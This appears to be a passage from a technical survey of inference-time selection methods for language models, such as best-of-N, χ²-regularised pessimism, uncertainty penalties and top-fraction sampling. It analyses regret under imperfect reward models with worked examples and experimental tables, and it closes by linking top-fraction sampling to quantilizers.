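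Best-of-N often achieves nearly the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as the KL-tilted policies. In an example from Beirami and colleagues with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the distributions are visibly different, but the trade-off curves almost coincide. A developer who cares only about this trade-off therefore loses little by using best-of-N, but one who needs a particular distribution would be better served by a sampler designed to produce it.

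### Overshooting the target

In the two-outcome example, the target returns a good response half the time. With a scorer that ranks good responses above bad ones, best-of-N returns a good response with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The table compares best-of-N with the exact rejection sampler, which uses M = 50.

| Draws N | Best-of-N, good responses | Best-of-N, error | Rejection sampler, good responses | Rejection sampler, error |
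|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.2% | 0.278 | 20.4% | 0.296 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.105 | 32.2% | 0.178 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.0002 | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.134 | 43.5% | 0.065 |
| 230 | 90.1% | 0.401 | 49.5% | 0.005 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.493 | 50.0% | 0.00002 |

Up to 68 draws, no selection rule gets closer to this target than best-of-N, and at 69 best-of-N matches it almost perfectly. After that, its error rises towards 0.5 with each extra draw. The rejection sampler's error falls more slowly at first but keeps falling, and from 88 draws onwards it is lower than that of best-of-N.

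Stopping at 69 samples would require knowing that the base policy succeeds 1% of the time, and this rate varies between prompts. On a prompt where it succeeds 5% of the time, best-of-69 returns a good response 97% of the time, while the KL-tilted policy with the same reward and β as before does so 84% of the time. A fixed N therefore does not correspond to a fixed β across prompts.

Overshooting the target is good if the score is accurate. A user who wants a working program would rather get one 90% of the time than 50%, and the 50% target was only a compromise to stay near the base policy. Overshooting may still be a problem if the target was chosen for variety, because best-of-N concentrates on the few highest-scoring responses when scores differ.

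Limiting how strongly the target favors high-scoring responses is useful when the score is wrong. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, when scores have no ties, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that the bottom half of responses by score are wrong, the next 40% are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong, and the top 0.1% are correct. Best-of-N then returns a correct response 40% of the time with one draw, 60% with four, 5% with fifty and 99% with five thousand, so the expected true reward changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as score rank increases. In that case, a developer with some true rewards to check against can look for a single best N.

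The effect of very large N depends on how often extreme scores come from extreme errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) models the score as the true reward plus an independent error. If the error has heavy tails, an enormous score almost always reflects an enormous error, so the expected true reward eventually returns to the base policy's average. With exponential tails, it levels off. With normal errors, it keeps rising towards the maximum, but extremely slowly. For example, if true rewards are spread evenly near the maximum and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected reward is about 0.13 below the maximum at a thousand draws and still about 0.10 below it at a million. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly compares the highest score among the correct responses with the highest among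 the incorrect ones. More draws help only if the correct responses have the stronger upper tail, which cannot be determined from a reward model's average accuracy.

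## Imperfect reward models and expected reward

The reward model errors discussed so far were made-up examples, such as the flawed proof that gets the top score. Huang and colleagues analyze such errors in general, assuming that a developer knows only how accurate the reward model is on typical responses from the base policy. They work out how much true reward a selection method may then have to give up.

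### Reward error and regret

For a fixed prompt, the reward error is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward on responses from the base policy:

ε_RM = √(E_{y∼π_ref}[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]).

The regret of a method is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is expected true reward, π̂ is the distribution of the responses the method returns, and π* is any policy one would like to match. For example, π* can be the base policy conditioned on the response being correct. It need not be a tilted policy built from the imperfect scores.

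Developers can keep ε_RM small by training the reward model on responses from the base policy, which is common practice. But a small average error still allows large errors on rare responses. If R = 1 and ε_RM = 0.01, the scores might be off by 0.01 on every response, by 0.1 on one response in 100, or by the full range of 1 on one response in 10,000. The last case is the most dangerous because selection makes rare responses common.

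The average ratio C limits how much worse the error can get. For any policy π with density ratio w and average ratio C_π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|r̂ − r*| = E_{π_ref}[w · |r̂ − r*|] ≤ √C_π · ε_RM.

If the average ratio is 10 and ε_RM is 0.01, the average error under π is at most 0.032. Most of the results below use this inequality.

### A floor for every algorithm

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below √C · ε_RM / 4. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε_RM, and a comparison policy with average ratio at most C for which the regret is at least this large.

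A simpler argument gives the same rate. Let R = 1, and suppose that the reward model gives every response a score of 1/2. Let G and H be disjoint groups of responses, each with probability 1/C under the base policy. The true reward is 1/2 + √C · ε_RM on one of the two groups and 1/2 everywhere else. Whichever group is better, the reward error is exactly ε_RM and the scores are the same, so the algorithm's probability of returning a response from each group is also the same. For at least one group, this probability is at most 1/2. Suppose that group is the better one. The base policy conditioned on it has an average ratio of C, and its expected true reward exceeds the algorithm's by at least √C · ε_RM/2.

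With C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, each group makes up 10% of the base policy's responses and the better group is worth 0.032 more, so the regret is at least 0.016. Drawing more responses doesn't help, because the scores contain no information about which group is better. (The proof by Huang and colleagues covers any base policy, but it uses negative true rewards, which their own assumptions exclude. The two-group argument stays within the permitted range as long as √C · ε_RM is at most 1/2.)

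This lower bound describes the worst case. A reward model with the same average error might make harmless mistakes, for instance by underrating responses that were already bad.

### Too few draws or too many

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε_RM)/N + √N · ε_RM,

provided that N is at least of order C · log(R/ε_RM). The first term covers the risk that N draws contain nothing as good as what π* would return, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the cost of overoptimisation. The average ratio of best-of-N is at most N, so the average error of the scores on the responses it selects is at most √N · ε_RM.

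The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical rejection sampler that targets π* and uses the same N draws. Best-of-N always returns a response that scores at least as high as the sampler's. The sampler's output is close to π* by the earlier E_M-divergence bound, where E_M is at most C/M. Taking M somewhat below N gives the first term. The scores overstate the true reward of best-of-N's responses by at most √N · ε_RM on average, which gives the second term. They may also understate the true reward of the sampler's responses, but only by about √C · ε_RM. The previous section's bound on the χ²-divergence of best-of-N implies an average ratio of only about N/2, so the overoptimisation term could be smaller by a factor of √2.

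The overoptimisation term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Take R = 1, ε_RM = 0.01 and N = 100, and suppose that the best response has a true reward of 1 but a score slightly below 1. One response in 200 has a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 1. A batch of 100 draws contains such a response 39% of the time, and best-of-N then returns it, so the regret is at least 0.039. For N = 10,000, the same ε_RM allows one response in 20,000 to have a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. Best-of-N again returns such a response 39% of the time, so the regret is at least 0.39.

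Setting the two terms equal, and ignoring the logarithm, gives N = (R · C/ε_RM)^(2/3) and a regret of order

(R · C · ε_RM²)^(1/3).

This cube-root rate is worse than the floor. If the reward error falls by a factor of ten, so does the floor, but the best-of-N guarantee falls only by a factor of 4.6.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the dependence on ε_RM cannot be improved for best-of-N. Their hard example has infinitely many responses. The base policy gives the i-th response probability 3/4^i and the target gives it 1/2^i, so the density ratio doubles at each step until it reaches a cap. If the cap takes effect after 20 steps, the largest ratio is about a million but the average ratio is only 7.7. With N draws, every selection rule misses responses that hold order 1/N of the target's probability, and those responses might hold all of the true reward. Best-of-N can also lose √N · ε_RM,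 which grows with N. The larger of these two losses is at least of order ε_RM^(2/3) for every N.

The hard problem in this theorem depends on N, so the theorem implies that choosing N from C and ε_RM alone cannot guarantee better than the cube-root rate. A developer who could test many values of N against true rewards on a particular problem might still do better.

Best-of-N also has a better guarantee when the largest ratio C∞ is small. Its regret is then at most of order R · exp(−N/C∞) + √N · ε_RM, and about C∞ · log(R/ε_RM) draws reduce this to √(C∞ · ε_RM²), up to a logarithmic factor. If the base policy solves a problem one time in ten and the target is the base policy conditioned on being correct, both C and C∞ are 10, and best-of-N matches the floor's rate. In the earlier example with a rare good response, C∞ is 10,000, so the bound is at least 1 for ε_RM = 0.01 and gives no guarantee.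 These bounds concern expected true reward. Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable view of best-of-N when measuring win rate, as the next section explains.

### A penalty that matches the error

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how widely it searches and how heavily its choice depends on the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Pessimism is a principle from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset. When the agent's estimate of a value is uncertain, it acts as if the true value were low.

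The algorithm aims at the policy π that maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2) · (C_π − 1).

Since C_π − 1 is the χ²-divergence from the base policy, this is the χ²-regularised policy. (Huang and colleagues include the factor of 1/2 in their definition of the divergence.) Its density ratio is

w(y) = max((r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0),

where the number λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio is linear in the score, and any response that scores below λ gets probability zero.

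The χ² penalty suits this problem because C_π also determines how badly the scores can mislead. Write Ĵ for expected score, and split the regret against π* into three parts:

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the first part is at most √C · ε_RM, where C is the average ratio of π*, and the last is at most √C_π · ε_RM. The middle part is at most (β/2) · (C − C_π), since π is the best policy for the penalised objective. Finally, √C_π · ε_RM is never more than (β/2) · C_π + ε_RM²/(2β). Adding everything up cancels C_π and leaves

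regret ≤ √C · ε_RM + βC/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

A large β keeps the policy too close to the base policy, which makes the second term large. A small β allows overoptimisation, which makes the third term large. Choosing β = ε_RM/√C gives a total of 2 · √C · ε_RM, which matches the floor up to a constant. A KL penalty doesn't produce this cancellation, because the KL divergence can be small even when C_π is very large. Earlier work on training with χ² regularisation, covered in a later section, showed that the KL-tilted policy can miss this rate for every β.

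### How InferenceTimePessimism works

The algorithm begins by drawing N responses and scoring them. It then estimates λ by requiring the density ratios of these draws to average one:

(1/N) · Σ_i max((r̂(y_i) − λ)/β, 0) = 1.

Sorting the scores makes this easy to solve. Suppose β = 0.2 and four draws score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If all four had positive ratios, λ would have to be 0.25, which is above the lowest score, so the lowest-scoring response gets a ratio of zero. Leaving it out gives λ = 0.33, which is above 0.2, so the next response also gets a ratio of zero. The remaining two give λ = 0.4, which is below both of their scores. The four ratios are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average one.

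The last stage is rejection sampling on N fresh responses. The cap is M = (R − λ)/β, the ratio for a response with the highest possible score. With R = 1 in the example, M = 3, so the sampler always accepts a response that scores 1, accepts one that scores 0.6 a third of the time, and never accepts one that scores below 0.4. The cap adds no error because no ratio exceeds M.

λ is never below −β, so the largest ratio is at most R/β + 1. About (R/β) · log(R/(β · ε_RM)) draws, up to a constant, are therefore enough for both the estimate of λ and the sampling. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no ratio is above 11. The KL-tilted policy with the same numbers can have ratios of up to exp(10), about 22,000.

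This comparison shows how quickly the ratios grow with the score, but the same β regularises the two policies by different amounts. In the two-outcome example, the base policy gives a good response 1% of the time. If good responses score 1 and bad ones 0, then with β = 0.1 the χ²-regularised policy returns a good response 10.9% of the time and the KL-tilted policy 99.6% of the time. To return good responses half of the time, the χ²-regularised policy needs β = 0.020 and the KL-tilted policy needs β = 0.218. The two policies are then identical, so sampling from them takes the same number of draws.

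### Why extra draws do not weaken the guarantee

InferenceTimePessimism targets a χ²-regularised policy that depends on β but not on N. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to this policy, after which further samples have almost no effect. With best-of-N, more samples keep shifting probability towards the highest-scoring responses.

In the flawed-proof example from the first section, response C has the highest score but a true reward of zero, while B has a true reward of 1.10. As N grows, the expected true reward of best-of-N peaks at 0.58 and then falls almost to zero. With β = 0.6, the χ²-regularised policy returns B 55% of the time and C 45% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.60. A rejection sampler for this policy approaches 0.60 as N grows and stays there. But β still has to be large enough, because with β = 0.1 the policy returns only C and its expected true reward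 is zero.

Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N once β is fixed. They note that actual performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

Reaching the floor's rate takes about R · √C/ε_RM draws. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because for any budget N up to order 1/ε_RM, every selection rule has a regret of order 1/N on some problem with a small average ratio. The right β also depends on C and ε_RM, which a developer rarely knows. Huang and colleagues advise making N as large as the computing budget allows and tuning only β.

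### The rates in numbers

The table uses C = 10, ε_RM = 0.01 and R = 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | Rate of regret | Regret | Draws N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any algorithm | √(C · ε_RM²) | 0.032 | – |
| Best-of-N with the best N | (R · C · ε_RM²)^(1/3) | 0.1 | about 100 |
| InferenceTimePessimism with the best β | √(C · ε_RM²) | 0.032 | about 316 |

Pessimism uses about three times as many draws as best-of-N and has about a third of the regret. Giving best-of-N the same 316 draws would raise its overoptimisation term from 0.1 to 0.18. Both differences are proportionally larger when the reward model is more accurate. At ε_RM = 0.001, best-of-N has a regret of 0.022 with 464 draws, and pessimism has a regret of 0.0032 with about 3,160 draws.

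The missing constants are substantial. The derivation above guarantees a regret of at most 0.063 for the exact χ²-regularised policy, before any sampling error. For best-of-N, the smallest upper bound on regret from the proof by Huang and colleagues, with its constants included, is about 0.4, at around 400 draws. Both bounds are for the worst reward model with the given error, so they poorly predict what either method would lose on a real task.

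### Experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, on 512 problems from the MATH benchmark, and on the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU. The base policies were open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The four reward models, from smallest to largest, were OASST, Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew random subsets of up to 8,192.

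With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew for best-of-N, but kept rising for InferenceTimePessimism. The next table gives some of the results at N = 8,192, as percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base policy, with standard errors.

| Base policy, task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
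| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, pessimism | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 57.3 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, best-of-N | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 22.5 ± 2.1 | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH, pessimism | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 46.2 ± 8.4 | 129.6 ± 11.6 | 91.4 ± 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH, best-of-N | −20.1 ± 8.3 | 47.5 ± 9.1 | 133.1 ± 12.2 | 102.1 ± 10.3 |

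Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in 28 of the 44 combinations of base policy, task and reward model, a lower average in 15, and the same average in one. The result depended mostly on the reward model. Pessimism was ahead in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but best-of-N was ahead in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Only six of the 44 exceed two standard errors if the two methods' standard errors are treated as independent. Five favour pessimism, all with OASST, and the sixth favours best-of-N, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM. Both methods answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might show that more of the differences are real. A small trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, was too noisy to show which method was better.

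The comparison also favours pessimism in one respect. Huang and colleagues report pessimism's results with the best β for each case, but fix best-of-N's only tunable setting, N, at 8,192. They found that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. The results are therefore good evidence that pessimism protects against a weak reward model when N is very large, but not that it beats a carefully tuned best-of-N.

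Huang and colleagues suggest that binary rewards explain the similar performance. Every answer in the main experiments is either right or wrong, so the natural comparison policy has C = C∞, the case where best-of-N has its better guarantee. (They describe this policy as uniform over the correct answers, but the equality actually holds for the base policy conditioned on being correct.) They expect a larger gap for finer measures of quality, such as whether every step of a proof is valid, but leave that test to future work.

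Pessimism can also be unnecessary. For one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, the answer with the highest ArmoRM score was correct. With enough samples, best-of-N always answers that question correctly, and a method that is less inclined to pick the highest-scoring answers only loses accuracy.

In the theory, the sampler returns a fresh response from the base policy when it rejects every draw, but in the experiments the researchers returned the best-of-N response instead. This caused a small dip in accuracy when β was small, because the sampler then rejects more draws and falls back on best-of-N more often.

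### Choosing the rule for each prompt

Since neither method is always better, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between them for each prompt, based on the distribution of scores near the maximum. It scales scores to between 0 and 1 and assumes that a score is within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). The tail is called heavy when κ is large. With κ = 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, while with κ = 0.1 only one in ten billion does.

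In their analysis, best-of-N and its soft version do better when the tail is light, and pessimism does better when the tail is heavy. Their method estimates κ from the sampled scores and adjusts the regulariser between the KL and χ² penalties. They report improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks.

The theoretical comparison is less informative than it looks. Hsu and colleagues represent pessimism by a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · r̂(y)/λ, where λ is meant to set the regularisation strength. Scores are never negative, so λ cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves the base policy weighted by the score, which matches the χ²-regularised policy only when β equals the average score. The shape of the score distribution also gives no direct evidence about where the scores are wrong.

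### Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to each response separately. They argue that χ² regularisation is too conservative in practice because it limits every departure from the base policy, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar and selects the response with the highest adjusted score, as best-of-N would.

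To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a small network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for a response, taken from its tenth layer in the main experiments. The training data are ordinary responses from the base policy, with no labels for correctness. The network predicts the features well for responses like those in its training data and less well for unusual ones, so the squared prediction error, α(y), serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The method then returns the draw with the highest value of

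r̂(y) − k · α(y),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. (The idea reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states where such a predictor fails.) Computing α costs about as much as computing the score.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the base policy and an OASST reward model, for N up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

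| Benchmark | Score only (best-of-N) | Penalty only | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution is 3.3 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N when each uses its best N, and 9.6 points more accurate at N = 512. The paper's headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the second compares caution at its best N with best-of-N at N = 512. The paper describes caution's improvement as monotonic, but its accuracy falls from 82.6% at its best N to 81.1% at N = 512. Even so, beating best-of-N at its best N is a stronger result than InferenceTimePessimism achieved in most cases.

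On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model than with it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, best-of-512 was right less than 2% of the time, so using the reward model hurt accuracy. The penalty alone selects the most familiar-looking response, and part of its success may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt specifies a format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues observe that many responses contain the right number in the wrong format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain on tasks where correct answers have no standard form.

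The choice of features matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 75%, compared with 81% for caution. Surprisingly, a predictor that fitted the features more closely worked slightly less well. They explain that such a predictor also predicts the features of unusual responses well, so it no longer detects those responses.

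They also prove a result for a simplified model in which responses are normally distributed vectors and both rewards are linear. The score is correct in some directions, but in others it responds to features that have no effect on the true reward. Best-of-N obtains a fixed fraction of the best true reward among the N draws, for example 71% if the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the relevant part. With caution, this fraction approaches 100% as N grows if the predictor learns only from responses in the directions where the score is correct. In this model the true reward of best-of-N keeps rising with N, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

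Caution has no guarantee like that of InferenceTimePessimism, and it is still subject to the floor. The predictor cannot detect reward model errors on responses that look ordinary, so Caution's advantage depends on the errors being concentrated on unusual responses. This seems to be true of the weak reward model on GSM8K but would need checking for each new reward model and task.

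## Imperfect reward models and win rate

Huang and colleagues measure both the reward model's error and the regret in units of reward. Sriraman and Block measure both by comparing pairs of responses, and find that best-of-N is close to optimal by these measures. The two results are compatible because the measures differ.

### Counting misordered pairs

Draw two responses from the base policy and compare them twice, once by score and once by true reward. For a reward r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if y has the higher reward, 0 if y′ does, and 1/2 if they tie. The pairwise error is

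ε_pw = E_{y,y′∼π_ref} |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|.

Without ties, the pairwise error is the probability that the scores put a random pair in the wrong order. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. In the flawed-proof example, the scores wrongly rank C above B, a pair that comes up 6% of the time. They also rank C above A, a pair that is tied under the true reward and comes up 12% of the time. The pairwise error is therefore 0.06 + 0.12/2 = 0.12.

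A method's success is its win rate against a fresh response from the base policy, judged by the true reward, with ties counting as one half. Its regret is the win rate of the comparison policy π* minus its own win rate.

Sriraman and Block give several reasons for these choices. Doubling every score changes the root-mean-square error ε_RM but not ε_pw or the response that best-of-N returns. Developers train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate chat models by win rate, so both measures match what they can observe. Recovering numerical rewards from comparisons is also hard, because under the Bradley–Terry model the data needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

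Either error can be small while the other is large. If the scores are ten times the true rewards, ε_pw is zero but ε_RM can be large. Conversely, suppose that 90% of responses have true rewards within a range of only 0.005, and that the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Then ε_RM is 0.01, but the scores misorder a quarter of the pairs within that group, so ε_pw is at least 0.2. Those mistakes barely reduce the reward, but each one counts as a full error in a comparison.

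### The guarantee for best-of-N

Suppose a policy makes no response more than L times as probable as the base policy does. It can then make misordered comparisons at most L times as frequent, so its win rate by score differs from its true win rate by at most L · ε_pw. The proof applies this fact twice. Write W for true win rate, Ŵ for win rate by score, and π*_M for the policy closest to π* among those whose density ratio never exceeds M. The regret of best-of-N then splits into three parts:

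[W(π*) − Ŵ(π*_M)] + [Ŵ(π*_M) − Ŵ(BoN)] + [Ŵ(BoN) − W(BoN)].

- Replacing π* by π*_M costs at most E_M, the total variation between them, and judging π*_M by score costs at most another M · ε_pw.
- A rejection sampler with the same N draws comes within exp(−N/M) of π*_M, and by score best-of-N does at least as well, as in the proof for expected reward.
- Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable, so judging it by true reward instead of score costs at most N · ε_pw.

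Adding these up gives

regret ≤ E_M + (M + N) · ε_pw + exp(−N/M).

With M = N/log(1/ε_pw), the exponential equals ε_pw, and the regret is of order N · ε_pw + E_M. Up to logarithms, that is N · ε_pw + E_N. (The theorem has an extra logarithm in its first term, which the proof doesn't need.)

Suppose that no density ratio of π* exceeds 50 and that ε_pw is 0.0001. The bound is smallest at about 265 draws, where it is 0.037, and rises to 0.505 at 5,000 draws. Such overoptimisation can actually occur. For example, ε_pw is also 0.0001 if one response in 20,000 is the worst possible but gets the top score, and the scores order everything else correctly. Best-of-265 then returns such a response 1.3% of the time, and best-of-5,000 does so 22% of the time.

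If we know only the average ratio C, then E_N is at most C/N, and balancing the two terms gives N = √(C/ε_pw) and a regret of order √(C · ε_pw). For C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.0001, this means about 316 draws and a regret of 0.032. InferenceTimePessimism had the same figures under expected reward with ε_RM = 0.01, while best-of-N had a higher regret of 0.1.

### No algorithm does much better

The matching lower bound applies to every algorithm that uses only samples and their scores. For any such algorithm and any ε below 1/2, there is a problem with ε_pw at most ε on which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times the minimum of M · ε + E_M over M.

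In the construction, the reward model gives every response the same score. For any algorithm, at least half of the base policy's probability lies on responses that the algorithm makes at most twice as probable as the base policy does. The true reward is 1 on a group of these responses with total base probability ε, and 0 on all other responses. The pairwise error is then ε(1 − ε), and the algorithm returns a member of the group with probability at most 2ε. A comparison policy that makes the group 50 times as probable as the base policy does returns a member with probability 50ε, so its win rate is higher by at least 24ε. For ε = 0.001 this is 0.024, about half of M · ε + E_M.

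The theorem assumes that no single response has positive probability. Real language models violate this assumption, but the argument only needs a group of responses with a suitable total probability. Like the floor in the last section, the bound describes the worst case.

Sriraman and Block also show that roughly this many draws are necessary. Suppose the scores are perfect, one response in M is good, and π* returns only good ones. A batch of N draws with no good response lowers the win rate by 1/2, so the regret is at least (1 − 1/M)^N/2. For M = 50, every algorithm needs at least 194 draws to bring the regret below 0.01.

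So best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in both regret and the number of samples. But the right N depends on ε_pw and π*, which a developer rarely knows.

### Why the verdicts differ

Under root-mean-square error, the amount a policy can lose depends on its average ratio, through √C_π · ε_RM, while under pairwise error it depends on the largest ratio. Pessimism helps in the first case because it can make a few responses far more probable while keeping the average ratio low. Best-of-N has an average ratio of about N/2, so its possible loss grows with the number of draws it needs to find rare good responses. Pessimism loses this advantage under pairwise error, because the misordered responses may be exactly the few whose probability the policy raises most.

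The goals, expected reward and win rate, also differ. Lower bounds for expected reward rely on placing large rewards on rare responses, and Sriraman and Block point out that these rewards barely affect the win rate. They call the earlier suboptimality "an artifact of the assumptions therein", which is fair if the goal is win rate but too strong in general.

Win rate suits tasks such as tone or helpfulness, where comparisons are the only evidence and a true numerical reward may not exist. But it saturates. Every response in the top 1% beats a base-policy response at least 99% of the time, so win rate hardly distinguishes among them.

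A policy can have a nearly optimal win rate but a much lower expected reward than the best policy when the best responses are much better than the rest. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a complete proof with reward 1, and all others have reward at most 0.01. The reward model ranks the proofs just below another 0.9% of responses and gets every other comparison right, so ε_pw is 0.000018. Best-of-1,000 almost never returns a proof. Compared with a policy that always does, it loses less than 0.002 in win rate but about 0.99 in expected reward. The theory for expected reward allows a loss this large, since C is 1,000 and √C · ε_RM is about 1. Sriraman and Block prove a related result, that a small ε_pw and a small E_M do not limit the regret in expected reward when rewards have no upper bound.

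Win rate is less likely to saturate when the comparison is with a stronger model than the base policy, as in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. The guarantee for best-of-N extends to this comparison if the stronger model makes no response more than L times as probable as the base policy does, but the overoptimisation term grows by a factor of L. For long responses from an unrelated model, L may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

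### Sampling from the top fraction

Even under win rate, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − R · E_M(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty subtracts R for each unit of probability above the cap of M times the base policy. Moving that unit to a better response gains at most R, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy under the cap gives the highest-scoring responses M times their base probability until the probabilities add up to one, which happens when those responses have a total base probability of 1/M. The solution is therefore the base policy restricted to its top 1/M of responses by score.

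One can approximate the target policy by drawing N responses, ranking them by score, and returning one at random from the top k = ⌈N/M⌉. With 1,000 draws and M = 50, this picks one of the best 20. The method uses only the ranking and needs no estimate of a normalising constant. When N is at most M, k is 1 and the method is the same as best-of-N.

More draws do no harm to the guarantee, because the procedure makes no response more than N/k times as probable, and N/k never exceeds M. The regret is at most of order

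E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N.

In the example where one response in 20,000 is terrible but gets the top score, the procedure with M = 50 returns such a response at most 0.25% of the time for any N, compared with 22% for best-of-5,000. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the more common choice when no guarantee for large N is needed.

### How close the sampled version comes

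The paper also incorrectly states that the procedure is within 1/N of the ideal top-1/M policy in total variation. When N = M, the procedure is best-of-N, and the probability that none of its draws is in the top 1/M is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 0.37.

For larger N, let K be the number of draws that truly belong to the top 1/M. If K is less than k, then k − K of the candidates come from below the threshold. When N is a multiple of M and scores have no ties, the total variation is exactly the average of max(k − K, 0)/k. K typically differs from k by about √k, so the error is roughly 0.4 · √(M/N). The win rate by score has an exact formula, 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), compared with 1 − 1/(2M) for the ideal policy. For M = 50:

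| Draws N | Candidates k | Total variation | Stated bound 1/N | Gap in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.02 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.088 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The gap in win rate shrinks as 1/N. Candidates below the threshold usually miss it narrowly, and candidates in other batches are slightly better than the ideal policy's average, which nearly cancels the loss. The regret theorem still holds because its proof computes win rates directly. The cancellation can fail against an arbitrary comparison model, because that model's responses may cluster right at the threshold. The paper's bound then has a term of order √(M/N).

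### Where the χ² penalty does worse

InferenceTimePessimism also has a guarantee that survives large N, but Sriraman and Block prove that its χ²-regularised target can have a win-rate regret any number of times larger than that of the top-fraction policy. Their example has three kinds of response. With convenient numbers:

| Response | Base probability | Score | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0 | Middle |
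| Good | 0.0196 | 0.1 | Best |
| Bad | 0.0004 | 1 | Worst |

The top-1/50 policy returns a bad response 2% of the time and a good one otherwise. The χ²-regularised policy weights responses by how far their scores exceed a threshold, so it favours the bad response, which scores much higher. Even with the best β, it returns a bad response 17% of the time. If good responses scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, this rate would fall to about 2%, although the ranking would be the same. A policy that depends on the size of scores can therefore do badly when the goal depends only on their ranking.

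### Quantilizers

The top-fraction policy has the same form as the quantilizer, an AI safety proposal that predates the policy's use for language models. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution over actions, ranked by utility. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described it in "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", a 2016 workshop paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The concern is that an agent maximising a utility function may cause harm that the function leaves out. The abstract gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

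The top-fraction policy limits harm of any kind, including harm that nobody has thought to measure. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the cost of response y. Since no density ratio exceeds M,

E_π[c(y)] = E_{π_ref}[w(y) · c(y)] ≤ M · E_{π_ref}[c(y)].

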